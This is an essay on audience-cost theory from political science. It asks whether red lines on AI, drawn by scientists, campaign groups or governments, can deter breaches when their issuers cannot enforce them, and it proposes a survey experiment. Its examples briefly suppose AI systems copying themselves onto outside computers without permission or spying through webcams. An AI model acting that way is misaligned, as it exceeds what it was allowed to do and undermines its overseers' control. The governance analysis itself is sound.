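# Who pays when AI red lines are crossed and the people who drew them cannot enforce them

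## What an audience cost is, and why it needs someone who can follow through

A red line is a publicly declared limit that nobody is supposed to cross, with or without a stated consequence. The phrase is most familiar from diplomacy and war, but scientists, campaign groups, companies and governments now draw red lines for artificial intelligence too. Political scientists have a theory of why a national leader's red line can work. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses standing at home, and foreign opponents take the threat seriously because they know this. This loss of standing is usually called an audience cost. Many of the people who draw red lines for AI have no voters to fear and no threat they could carry out, so it is not obvious that the theory applies to them.

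After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, President George H. W. Bush publicly threatened Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) cites the episode as a case of explicit commitment, in contrast to the vague policy that Bush and his successor, Bill Clinton, followed over Bosnia. Bush commanded the forces that would carry out the threat, and the voters who heard him make it could vote him out.

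The other line comes from the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a short article by members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. It proposes that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. Russell and his co-contributors cannot fine a company or close a data centre. They discuss fines, liability and automatic shutdown, but other people would have to impose them. They also say that listing a line does not mean they want it written into regulation, so theirs is more a candidate line than a declared one. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety had already published a comparable idea in a joint statement from Beijing.

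Some AI red lines limit what people may do with the technology. The EU AI Act, for instance, restricts how people may use AI-based video surveillance. Other red lines limit what a system may do, whoever is asking. Under one such line, an AI agent must not spy on people through their webcams, even if spying would help it finish a legitimate task. Russell and his colleagues expect limits on use to work mostly through penalties after the fact, like other rules for human conduct, while limits on system behaviour may also need design requirements, licensing or certification before release. In both cases the target, meaning the actor whose conduct the line is supposed to restrain, is a person or an organisation. If a system broke a ban on self-replication, for example, its developer would pay the fine.

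### Threats, warnings, promises and demands

The economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, defined a threat as a statement that the speaker will do something if the other side misbehaves, even though the speaker would clearly prefer not to do it when the time came. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, Schelling suggests calling the statement a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is warning him, because she would do that anyway. If she says that she will shoot him, she is making a threat, because she would presumably prefer not to.

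AI scientists usually use "warning" more loosely than Schelling does, to mean that harm will follow if somebody crosses the line, though the speaker will not cause it. This looser sense is the one that matters for most AI red lines. As with Schelling's warnings, speaking does not change the speaker's own incentives, so she only has to convince others that she is telling the truth, which Schelling thought could be difficult enough.

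Schelling found promises harder to define. He leans towards defining a promise as a commitment that the party receiving it can choose to enforce or release. By that definition, a company's public pledge to stop work on a dangerous model is barely a promise unless someone outside the company can enforce it. Most corporate pledges are promises in the weaker, everyday sense of a statement that the speaker will or won't do something. Schelling adds that enforcement needs both an authority able to punish and some way to tell whether punishment is due. AI pledges can lack either.

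Finally, a demand is a statement that someone else should prevent or punish a breach. This enforcer is usually a government and sometimes the developer itself.

The distinctions matter because they determine how the issuer, the person or body that declares the line, can go wrong. An issuer who threatens or promises to act and then does nothing has broken her word. An issuer who warns may turn out to be mistaken. An issuer whose demand everybody ignores has neither broken her word nor been mistaken, so it is hard to see what she could be inconsistent about.

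### Fearon's model

Schelling had an early version of the theory. The kind of threat he described needs a commitment behind it, and one way to commit is to make it more painful for oneself not to follow through, for example by arranging to look like a coward in public. The penalty has to be large enough. In one of his games, a self-imposed penalty smaller than 3 is useful to neither player, one between 3 and 4 is useful to only one of them, and one larger than 4 would be useful to both. In the middle range, the other player loses because he cannot impose a large enough penalty on himself.

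The political scientist Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, built a model of international crises on this idea. Two leaders dispute a prize, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the more a leader loses by backing down.

*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) quotes a passage in which Fearon separates two kinds of loss, a distinction the argument depends on. The first is the loss of the issue itself. A leader who gives up a province loses the same province whether he concedes on the first day or after three months of speeches. The second is whatever the crisis adds, including the physical cost of mobilising, the risk of accidental war, and the reaction of audiences at home and abroad to a leader who made a show of force and then retreated. The domestic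 part of that reaction is the audience cost, which is the harm a leader suffers at home for making a public threat or promise and not keeping it, beyond the harm of the bad outcome. Some of it may be annoyance that he threatened anyone in the first place. The part that comes purely from the gap between his words and his deeds is the inconsistency cost, and most of the arguments about the theory are about the size of this part.

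In Fearon's argument, a public threat exposes a leader to a cost if he backs down. A leader who does not intend to fight has reason to avoid that risk, so his opponent can take the threat as evidence that he is willing to fight. The threat can also make a leader who would have let the matter drop prefer fighting to retreat, which Fearon calls being locked in. If the opponent sees that the leader will fight, for either reason, and does not think the prize worth a war, he gives way. If both sides lock themselves in before either has learned enough about the other, the result is a war that neither wanted at the outset.

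Fearon concluded that leaders with strong domestic audiences, especially democratic leaders, are less likely to back down and can signal their intentions more clearly than dictators. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, thinks this underrates dictators. She argues that it matters whether domestic groups can and will coordinate to punish the leader, and whether they mind his backing down. Neither condition requires elections, so her version is more useful for scientific bodies and campaign groups, which have audiences of a sort but no voters.

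Whether any of this happens much in real crises is disputed, and Snyder and Borghard think that it mostly does not.

### A worked example

Suppose that conceding quietly is worth 0 to a leader and fighting is worth −5. Backing down after a public threat is worth −*a*, where *a* is the audience cost. These values leave out the loss of the issue itself, which is the same whichever way he concedes.

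If the audience cost *a* is 3, a leader whose threat is defied loses 3 by backing down and 5 by fighting, so he backs down. An opponent who knows these numbers will treat the threat as a bluff. If *a* is 8, the leader loses less by fighting, so the threat is believable even though he would never have chosen this war. The threat becomes credible when *a* exceeds 5, the cost of fighting. Tomz (2009) states the general condition in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*: a challenge is credible when the challenger would find retreat worse than war.

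Real opponents do not know the numbers. The table shows what three different leaders do once the other side has defied them.

| Value of fighting to the leader | No public threat | Threat with *a* = 3 | Threat with *a* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | fights | fights | fights |
| −5 | concedes (0) | backs down (−3) | fights (−5) |
| −12 | concedes (0) | backs down (−3) | backs down (−8) |

The leader in the top row wants the war, so his threat is a warning in Schelling's sense, and it is true without any audience cost. The middle row shows lock-in, where a leader who would otherwise concede will fight because he has made the threat. The leader in the bottom row bluffs and loses 8 for it, so he has good reason not to make the threat. An opponent who hears a threat and knows that *a* is 8 should therefore think it more likely that he faces one of the first two leaders.

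Suppose that, for the target, crossing the line is worth 4 if nobody reacts and −6 if the leader fights, while respecting it is worth 0. If the target puts the chance of a fight at *p*, crossing is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*, so the target holds back once *p* is above 0.4. The audience cost *a* isn't in this formula and matters to the target only because it affects *p*.

The sum also takes *a* as given, but there are three views about its value. Most audience-cost theorists think that the public punishes a leader who retreats. Others, as Tomz sets out, expect no reaction, either because citizens understand that bluffing can be sensible or because they care only about the outcome. A few think that the public might reward a leader for trying, which would make *a* negative. Tomz's survey experiments support the first view.

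In Fearon's full model *a* grows with time, so the prospect of audience costs can settle a dispute before either leader incurs any. Suppose fighting costs each side 5, and the audience cost grows by 2 a week for the first leader and by 1 a week for the second. After two and a half weeks, the first leader would rather fight than retreat, while the second would still rather retreat. The second leader can foresee this. He would have to retreat by then anyway, and waiting only raises his audience cost, so he retreats at once and the first leader takes the prize.

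That result assumes that both leaders know all the costs. Özyurt drops that assumption and lets each side think the other may be the stubborn kind who never retreats. Having the more excitable audience, and so a larger *a*, can then be a disadvantage, even for heads of state. In his equilibrium the side with less at stake at home quits at a faster rate, so if it has not quit yet, its opponent becomes convinced sooner that it is stubborn. This matters when the prize is small compared with the cost of war, or when both sides already have a fair reputation for resolve.

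### Without the option to fight

A scientist or a campaign group that declares a line cannot fight when somebody crosses it. The issuer does not have the option of fighting for −5, so she gets −*a*. Raising *a* from 3 to 8, or even to 800, makes her worse off, but *p* stays at zero and crossing is still worth 4 to the target, so she has no leverage.

Evidence on national leaders supports the same conclusion. According to a reviewer's summary, the political scientist McManus found in *Statements of Resolve* that leaders' public statements of resolve influence adversaries most when the leader has both the military and the domestic political capacity to follow through.

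A determined issuer can still show that she means it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands, which creates a cost only if the issuer fails to follow through, from sinking costs, which means bearing them in advance, as a state does when it mobilises troops. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to campaign has sunk a cost. Her sacrifice is decent evidence that she believes what she says about the danger, but it gives the developer no reason to expect consequences.

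There are exceptions. Schelling reprints a British account of the Bhats and Chárans, bards in western India who guarded shipments of bullion and guaranteed agreements between chiefs. If robbers approached, the bard threatened to gash himself with a dagger and, as a last resort, kill himself unless they left. According to the account, this generally worked because people dreaded the disgrace and the guilt of causing bloodshed. So someone who can harm only himself may still have leverage if the target cares about the harm and he really will do it, but few AI companies would care that much about a professor's embarrassment.

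More ordinary exceptions involve a smaller sanction that the issuer does control, such as refusing to collaborate. The issuer gives up little by refusing, so a modest *a* is enough to make the threat believable. But the sanction also has to outweigh the target's gain from crossing the line. If a boycott takes 1 off a gain of 4, crossing is still worth 3, and the target will cross even if the threat is perfectly credible.

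The remaining option is to rely on someone else to follow through. Schelling's list of ways to commit oneself includes handing the final decision to another party who will have a motive to carry it out. Someone who issues a demand is trying to do something similar, but she can only ask a government to act. Her demand has some effect if it makes the target think a regulator is more likely to act, but the regulator has to follow through.

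### Where the cost could fall

That leaves the question of who pays when someone crosses a line that its issuer could not defend. There are three candidates.

The people who issue red lines have no office to lose, but colleagues, donors, journalists and officials can stop believing them. This loss of belief is a credibility cost, a broader category that includes audience costs. The cost should depend on what the issuers said. Those who warned of harm can be accused of raising a false alarm if none appears, while those who only made a demand can easily answer that it was never their job to act.

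Governments could also have stepped in. But a government that never adopted the line made no commitment it could break, so its inconsistency cost is zero. Voters might still punish it for the harm itself, if there is any and they connect it to the government. Joint action brings a further problem. Schelling gives the example of twenty men held up by one robber with six bullets. They could disarm him by threatening to rush him together, but they must first agree among themselves to make the threat.

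The last candidate is the idea of a red line itself. If people cross line after line and nothing happens, targets may come to assume a low *p* for every line, including those with a capable enforcer. Issuers who had nothing to do with the earlier lines would then bear the consequences. This is plausible but much harder to check than the other two.

Vagueness interferes with all three. Snyder and Borghard point out that if a leader warns of unspecified consequences, at no particular time, for an ill-defined act, the public has nothing to hold him to. A breach can only be judged against the line as its issuer published it, and Russell and his colleagues concede that several of their own examples are hard to define precisely. For example, whether an answer counts as advising on weapons of mass destruction depends on the intent and prior knowledge of the person asking.

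Five questions therefore apply to any case:

1. Who issued the line?
2. What consequence did the issuer name?
3. Could the issuer deliver it?
4. Did the target breach the line, going by its published wording?
5. Who punished whom?

Kuwait is an easy case because the president who drew the line threatened force and had plenty of it. When Iraq kept its army in Kuwait past the United Nations deadline of January 1991, an American-led coalition drove it out. President George H. W. Bush followed through, so nobody can tell from the episode whether American voters would have punished him for backing down. Much of the historical record has this defect, because leaders who expect heavy punishment for bluffing tend not to bluff. This selection effect is why researchers turned to surveys to measure audience costs.

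## Survey experiments on leaders who break their word

To avoid the selection effect, political scientists ask people about a fictional president. They randomly assign each person to read either a short story in which he threatens another country and backs down or one in which he never makes the threat. If the two groups rate him differently by more than chance would explain, the threat is the reason.

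### Tomz's experiment

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, told American respondents about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, he said he would send troops if the attack continued, but sent none when it did. The neighbour gets no American help in either version, so the difference between the president's ratings shows the effect of making the threat, separate from the effect of the invasion itself.

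The president fared 16 percentage points worse after making an empty threat. Tomz also randomly varied the invader's form of government, motive and power, and the stakes for the United States, and the penalty appeared across a wide range of these conditions. It was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, for example with a display of force, which fits Fearon's assumption that audience costs rise as a crisis goes on. Politically active respondents reacted most strongly.

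Tomz also asked people why they disapproved. *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72% did so because the president said one thing and did another, or 61% excluding those who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation. Most of Tomz's respondents worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority mentioned honesty for its own sake. A voter may mind her president's empty threat because other countries will take advantage of it, but she has no such reason to mind when a company crosses a red line drawn by someone outside government, such as a professor.

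A 16-point penalty does not by itself make a threat credible, because fighting might lower the president's approval more, and Tomz's respondents never rated a president who fought. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, noted this gap and ran two large survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

### What the penalty is made of

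Comparing a president who stays out with one who threatens and retreats has another problem. The retreating president has broken his word, but he has also threatened a war, and some people would have disliked him for that however it ended. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call this dislike of the threat itself a belligerence cost. To separate it from the inconsistency cost of breaking his word, their experiment included a president who makes the threat and carries it out.

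Invented figures show why the split matters. Suppose that two audiences, one dovish and one hawkish, rate three presidents as follows.

| Audience | Stays out | Threatens and fights | Threatens and backs down | Tomz's measure | Belligerence cost | Inconsistency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | 60% | 45% | 40% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Hawks | 40% | 60% | 20% | 20 | −20 | 40 |

Tomz's measure subtracts the third rating from the first and gives 20 points for both audiences. But the doves mostly object to the threat. They barely care whether the president keeps it, so once he has made it, they give him little reason to fight. The hawks liked the threat and are furious about the retreat. A president who answers to hawks is locked in by his words, and one who answers to doves mostly isn't. (The split is rough, because ratings of the president who fights also include what people think of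 the war.)

Kertzer and Brutger concluded that experiments like Tomz's may exaggerate the public's dislike of inconsistency, and that a leader's audience costs depend a good deal on which voters he answers to. Two years later, Brutger and Kertzer (2018) reported a similar divide over the country's reputation in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*. Hawks worried about looking inconsistent, while doves worried just as much about looking belligerent.

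A third ingredient may be incompetence, since a president who threatens and then retreats might seem to have misjudged the situation. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) argues that the stories in earlier experiments did not separate incompetence, belligerence and inconsistency. It also questions whether the evidence supports the usual account that voters punish empty threats for tarnishing the nation's honour.

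The 16 points are best read as an upper estimate of the pure inconsistency cost for an average audience. The true figure could be higher for hawks.

### Promises not to act

In his 1861 inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln promised not to invade the seceding Southern states. By the end of June he was holding war councils to authorise an attack on Southern forces in Virginia. Levy and colleagues use him as an example of "backing in", which means breaking a promise to refrain from acting, as opposed to backing out of a threat. They reason that if the public dislikes inconsistency itself, it should punish leaders for backing in too.

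This is closer to AI commitments than Tomz's scenario is, because a developer that pledges not to release a certain kind of model breaks the pledge by releasing one.

Levy and colleagues kept Tomz's scenario and most of his wording but dropped the randomized background details. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and split them at random into six groups of about 370. The table gives the share of each group that approved of how the president had handled the situation.

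| What the president said | What he did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would send troops | Sent none | 29% |
| Would send troops | Sent none, citing new information | 65% |

Levy and colleagues isolated the effect of inconsistency by comparing presidents who took the same action. Presidents who sent no troops lost 22 points for breaking a threat (95% confidence interval 16 to 30), while those who sent troops lost 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out (4 to 19). The difference between the two penalties is statistically significant.

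The same figures also show what a president would want to do after he has spoken. If he has promised to stay out, staying out earns him 10 points more approval than fighting. If he has threatened to send troops, fighting earns him 24 points more than retreating. His words therefore reverse which choice is more popular, which is the kind of lock-in Fearon described.

I find the reversal more impressive than the 24 points, since the story leaves out how many soldiers died and whether the intervention worked. In this survey, a president who fights gets credit for keeping his word without having to explain the casualties.

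The penalty for breaking a promise to stay out has also failed to replicate. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), a preprint not yet peer reviewed when it appeared, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. Presidents who backed out of a threat still lost support, but those who went to war after promising not to did no worse than presidents who had been consistent. American forces were leaving Afghanistan that summer, and it is unknown whether this affected the answers. The preprint suggests that researchers may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that it matters only at certain times or in certain contexts. In either case, the finding on broken promises, which bears most directly on pledges, is less secure than the finding on threats.

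Levy and colleagues offer a reason why the public might punish a broken promise to stay out less than a broken threat, and it would apply to many corporate pledges. The president's threat in their experiment named the event that would trigger it, so anyone could see when he had failed to act. His promise had no conditions. They suspect, but did not test, that respondents heard it as "we will stay out at this time" and so did not see a later change of course as a blatant breach.

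A related experiment studied deliberately vague threats. American officials have sometimes hinted that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, and critics feared that a president who had hinted at this would feel bound to do it. In Peace Research Center Prague's *Do ambiguous nuclear threats create a commitment trap*, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf found no evidence of this trap.

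### Presidents with an excuse

Two rows of the table concern a president who explains himself, a variation Levendusky and Horowitz introduced in 2012. In their study, as Levy and colleagues report it, 33% approved of a president who never got involved, and 39% approved of one who made a threat and then backed down, citing new information. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the excuse removed the penalty for backing down.

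Levy and colleagues found a much larger effect. When a president backed down and said that new information showed intervention was not in the country's interest, and that military experts agreed, his approval was 36 points higher than when he backed down without explanation, and 14 points higher than when he had stayed out all along. For a president who broke a promise to stay out, an explanation raised approval by only 10 points. Part of the reason may be that respondents who got no explanation were 8 points more likely to assume the president had acted on new information if he had gone to war than if he had backed down.

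This is a problem for the theory. A president who retreats without explanation does 24 points worse than if he had fought. With the excuse, he does 12 points better by retreating than by fighting, so he is no longer locked into fighting. An opponent who expects the president to find a few agreeable experts has little reason to believe the threat.

The excuse in that story combined new intelligence with expert agreement, so Levy and colleagues ran a follow-up survey that separated them. Each reduced the penalty, though new intelligence reduced it slightly more. Expert agreement could help a government that wants to abandon an AI commitment, if it can find scientists who say the danger has passed. Scientists who keep saying the danger remains would make that excuse harder to use. Nobody has tested either possibility with AI, but speaking out is a more realistic way for scientists to influence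 a government than making threats.

The Paris climate agreement offers a comparison outside war. It has no fines and relies on countries criticising each other. Tingley and Tomz (2022) ran survey experiments on this naming and shaming in the United States and found that criticism from foreign countries made Americans more supportive of compliance, even though the critics could not enforce it. Criticism from a campaign group may carry less weight than criticism from foreign governments.

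### Whether observers believe the threat

All of these experiments measure the punishment, but the theory also requires that the other side expect it. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested this on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018). The legislators found both public commitments that would be damaging to break and costs incurred in advance to be credible signals of resolve, but how credible depended heavily on their general views about foreign policy.

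*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), a preprint, asked a sample of Americans to judge how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which varied several features of the crisis at once. Public threats were more convincing than private ones, as audience-cost theory predicts, but the difference was small.

In *How do Observers Assess Resolve* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo found that people see democracies as less resolved than autocracies. This goes against Fearon, who expected democratic leaders to face stronger domestic audiences. The Israeli legislators and American citizens in these studies were not the targets of a threat, so the results are weak evidence of how a hostile government would react.

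### What a survey leaves out

In every experiment on punishment, the researcher reminds respondents of the threat a few sentences before asking for a rating. Real voters may have missed or forgotten the original statement, and the president's allies will tell them he never quite said it. So the surveys measure what people think of a broken threat once they know about it, but not how many would know.

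The lack of detail in these experiments is probably a more serious problem than their use of an imaginary president. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated a range of survey experiments with different degrees of realism. They found that whether the situation was hypothetical made no substantive difference, but adding detail about the context made the effects smaller. Real crises come with a great deal of detail, which is a reason to expect a smaller penalty outside the survey.

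Random assignment solves the selection effect by including threats that no sensible leader would have made, so the average penalty may differ from the penalty for threats that leaders choose to make. Disapproval also doesn't commit a respondent to anything, and one who disapproves of a president over one invasion may still vote for him because of taxes.

Levy and colleagues' sample was also younger and better educated than the American public. In the sample, 86% were under 44, compared with 44% of American adults, but the results were similar when they analysed subgroups separately. For AI red lines, the audience that matters may be officials, journalists and other researchers rather than the general public. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on elites and on the public and concluded that political scientists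 exaggerate the difference between them, so public samples are a reasonable place to start.

### An experiment on red lines without enforcers

No published experiment seems to have used a scientist, a campaign group or a summit as the speaker, or to have tested a broken commitment about AI. The existing designs would need only modest changes to cover these cases.

Suppose a panel of scientists declares that no AI system may copy itself onto outside computers without permission. Every respondent then reads that a company's system has done so, but the accounts differ in what the scientists said beforehand and what happened afterwards.

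| Group | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The panel says nothing | Nobody acts |
| Warning | The panel says that serious harm will follow | Nobody acts, and no harm appears within a year |
| Demand | The panel asks the government to punish any breach | The government does nothing |
| Empty threat | Panel members say they will refuse to work with the company | They go on working with it |
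| Kept threat | Panel members say they will refuse to work with the company | They refuse |
| Broken promise | The government adopts the line and promises a fine | It imposes none |

The panel's approval in the silence group minus its approval in the demand group is the approval it loses when a demand is ignored. If the argument about demands is right, this loss should be near zero. The difference between the kept-threat and empty-threat groups measures the inconsistency cost for scientists, though it also includes any approval or dislike of the boycott itself. Some respondents may also resent scientists for giving companies orders at all. This would be the equivalent of a belligerence cost, and would appear as a difference between the silence and kept-threat groups.

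Respondents would rate the panel, the government and the company separately on the seven-point approval scale that Levy and colleagues used. They would also say how likely others are to believe the next statement from the panel and from the government. Finally, they would read about a new red line on a different subject, issued by a regulator that can impose fines, and say whether they expect companies to respect it. If people who read about an unpunished breach are less likely to expect this than people who read about the kept threat, the damage has spread to red lines in general.

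Respondents give up nothing when they give a rating, so the researchers should add a choice that involves real money. They could pay each respondent a small bonus and let her keep it or donate part of it to the panel. To find out whether people notice broken commitments unprompted, they could show half the sample the original statement two weeks earlier, among other news items, and leave that statement out of the later story.

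The main practical obstacle is sample size. With two groups of *n* people and approval near 50%, the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*, at the usual 5% significance level, is

*n* ≈ 3.92 / *d*²

Detecting a difference of 12 points takes about 270 people per group. If the panel loses only 5 points when its demand is ignored, each group needs about 1,570 people, or roughly 9,400 for all six. Levy and colleagues' groups of about 370 could reliably detect differences of around 10 points, so a survey of that size could easily miss a small penalty for scientists. To claim that the penalty is close to zero, the researchers would need the larger sample, and they should say in advance how small a penalty they would count as negligible.

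## Snyder and Borghard's search for punished bluffs, and Syria in 2013

Surveys measure how people rate an imaginary president who has just broken his word. Snyder and Borghard searched the international crises since 1945 for real leaders whom voters had punished for breaking theirs, and found hardly any. The subtitle of their article, "A Penny, Not a Pound", reflects their estimate that the punishment is small.

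### How they chose the cases

Snyder and Borghard searched a standard catalogue of crises by the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld for democracies that had threatened authoritarian states. The United States took part in 54 crises, more than twice as many as any other democracy. For each of these, they recorded how clear the American threat was, whether a show or use of force accompanied it, and how the crisis ended. They surveyed the other democracies less formally.

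They then picked the crises in which audience-cost theory ought to do best. They looked for a clear ultimatum, preferably accompanied by troop or ship movements, or for domestic politics that seemed to favor the theory. For example, officials might have privately feared punishment for backing down, or scholars might have concluded that a leader's own rhetoric had trapped him. If the theory explains these cases poorly, it's unlikely to explain the rest any better.

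The best evidence for the theory would be a public that opposed force before the threat and then punished the leader for not using it. Such a public got the policy it wanted, so it could only be objecting to the leader's broken word. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this. When the public already wanted force, the reason for punishment is unclear, because voters may be angry that the leader didn't use it. For the remaining cases, they used polls, legislative speeches and newspaper commentary to find out what critics had objected to. They also looked for signs that the other government had considered the leader's position at home.

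### Four crises

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a company owned by British and French investors ran. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, then gave both sides 12 hours to pull back from the canal and threatened to intervene with whatever strength it took. Nasser refused. The British and French bombed his airfields, landed a small force and stopped on 6 November, after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

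Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, issued a clear ultimatum and then failed to enforce it. Snyder and Borghard collected Gallup polls that show what the British thought.

| 1956 | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Should Britain tell Egypt to accept its proposals or face troops? | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Is Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to take military action? | 49% | 36% |
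| December | Was it right to accept the ceasefire? | 53% | 34% |

The British had not wanted the ultimatum, and most were glad when the fighting stopped. Eden's approval stayed roughly level. He resigned in January 1957 because of his health, perhaps also under mild pressure from Conservative hawks, and his party won a larger majority in 1959. Critics attacked him for getting into the war and for lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, became more popular.

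The Iran hostage crisis seems to fit the theory better at first. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. On 17 April 1980 President Jimmy Carter said that if new sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was some sort of military action. A week later he launched a rescue mission, had to abort it, and never used force again. He lost the election that November.

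But the public had turned hawkish months before the threat. In January 58% of Americans already thought that Carter should have taken stronger action. After the failed rescue 70% said that he had been right to try and should try again, so they disliked the weakness and incompetence of his policy. Snyder and Borghard read every story in a large newspaper archive that contained the words "Iran", "hostage" and "Carter", and found no direct complaint about a gap between his threats and his actions. They acknowledge that their evidence is incomplete, because no pollster asked directly about that gap.

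The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's account of the 1962 war between India and China fits the theory well. In 1959, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his diplomatic correspondence with China and denounced China in Parliament. In Lebow's account, this aroused a nationalist anger that later made compromise impossible. Snyder and Borghard think Nehru had wanted a hard line from the start. At the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down, he decided to push troops forward. Indians who opposed concessions did so because they saw China as an aggressor and expected to beat it.

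The Cuban missile crisis provides the best evidence of a leader worrying about audience costs. On 4 September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned of the gravest consequences if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. He soon learned that it was already installing them. On 16 October he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care, because saying that the United States would not accept missiles and then doing nothing would increase the risks. A week later he and his brother Robert agreed that Congress would have impeached him if he had not acted.

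Snyder and Borghard accept that Kennedy feared punishment at home, but they attribute his fear mainly to opinion that was already hawkish before he said anything. He issued his warning in response to Republican pressure, and it was loose enough to leave him a choice of actions. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the administration had promised only to act, without saying how. Kennedy chose a blockade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

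Snyder and Borghard conclude that no dovish public punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a threat. Of their four main cases, only Suez had a reluctant public and a leader who then backed down. Their conclusion therefore rests on one well-documented crisis and on their failure to find a counterexample elsewhere.

### Why they think the cost is small

Their first reason is that leaders avoid threats that would commit them. An earlier study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had found no twentieth-century crisis in which a threat created a commitment the leader did not already have. When China was shelling the Taiwanese-held islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1954 and 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower kept his threats vague to keep American doves on his side. When he did say that he would use tactical nuclear weapons, loud protests at home and abroad led him to change course and send an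 admiral to propose that Taiwan evacuate the islands. Similarly, *Going Private* (Baum 2004) describes how presidents often prefer to handle a crisis out of public view when the stakes are modest, giving up whatever credibility a public threat would add.

A vague threat also gives a leader ways to avoid carrying it out. He can say that the other side's action was not the kind he meant, that a concession elsewhere has made force unnecessary, or that some minor gesture fulfilled the threat. One of Snyder and Borghard's examples of such a gesture is boycotting the other country's Olympics.

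The public also cares more about the policy itself than about whether it matches what the leader said. When President Bill Clinton threatened to invade Haiti in 1994, only 31% of Americans supported intervention. Support rose only to 41% even after Haiti's rulers gave in. Clinton therefore risked more at home by invading than by backing down. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, reaches a similar view from survey experiments with Nicholas Sambanis, in which perceived incompetence lowered a leader's approval by 28%, far more than inconsistency did.

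Concern for national honour is real, but Snyder and Borghard argue that it does not depend on an explicit threat. In early April 1980, before Carter threatened military action, 71% of Americans agreed that the hostage crisis made their country look weak and helpless. After the Indian public learned of the border dispute in 1959, critics attacked the defence minister, Krishna Menon, for neglecting the army and seeking friendship with China, though he had not backed away from any threat. A leader whose country is humiliated can lose support without having made a threat, so the loss is not an audience cost in Fearon's sense.

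Finally, the authoritarian governments that democracies threaten do not seem to reason as the theory requires. According to one of Nasser's advisers, Nasser dropped a plan to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war after he saw film of an antiwar rally in London's Trafalgar Square. Eden's dependence on the public made his ultimatum less believable. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev assured Kennedy in Vienna that a withdrawal from Berlin would not damage American prestige because everybody would understand, which suggests he had little sense of how much it would hurt a president at home.

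### The selection effect

An obvious test of the theory is whether leaders who back down lose office more often, especially in democracies. Snyder and Borghard cite one such test, by Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco, which suggested that democratic leaders were punished no more than others. Schultz argued in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) that the selection effect biases such tests against the theory.

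Suppose three dictators and three elected leaders are each deciding whether to bluff, and a bluff works half the time. A leader gains 4 if the bluff works and incurs an audience cost if it fails. On average, bluffing is then worthwhile only for leaders whose audience cost is below 4.

| | Their audience costs | True average | Who bluffs | Average among those who bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | All three | 2 |
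| Elected leaders | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | Only the one with 3 | 3 |

A historian who studies failed bluffs will conclude that elected leaders pay only 1 more than dictators, when the true difference is 3. He will also underestimate what leaders in general would pay. Schultz used a formal model and simulations to show that direct tests have both faults. (The example keeps the chance of success fixed. In Fearon's model a higher audience cost would also make a threat more believable.)

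Snyder and Borghard reply that the argument goes too far. Audience costs only work if leaders take some risk of punishment, and leaders sometimes fail to carry out their threats, so historians can see what happens to them. This is a fair reply to the claim that the theory can't be tested, but a weaker one to Schultz's point about the size of audience costs, since a leader like Eden may have issued his ultimatum partly because he expected to survive a retreat. If the selection effect holds, most of the failed bluffs in the record will resemble Suez in this respect.

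### The 2012 exchange

*Security Studies* ran a symposium in 2012 titled *Do audience costs exist?* The historian Marc Trachtenberg had just published a review of past crises that also found little sign of audience costs, and two of the symposium's replies are relevant to both studies.

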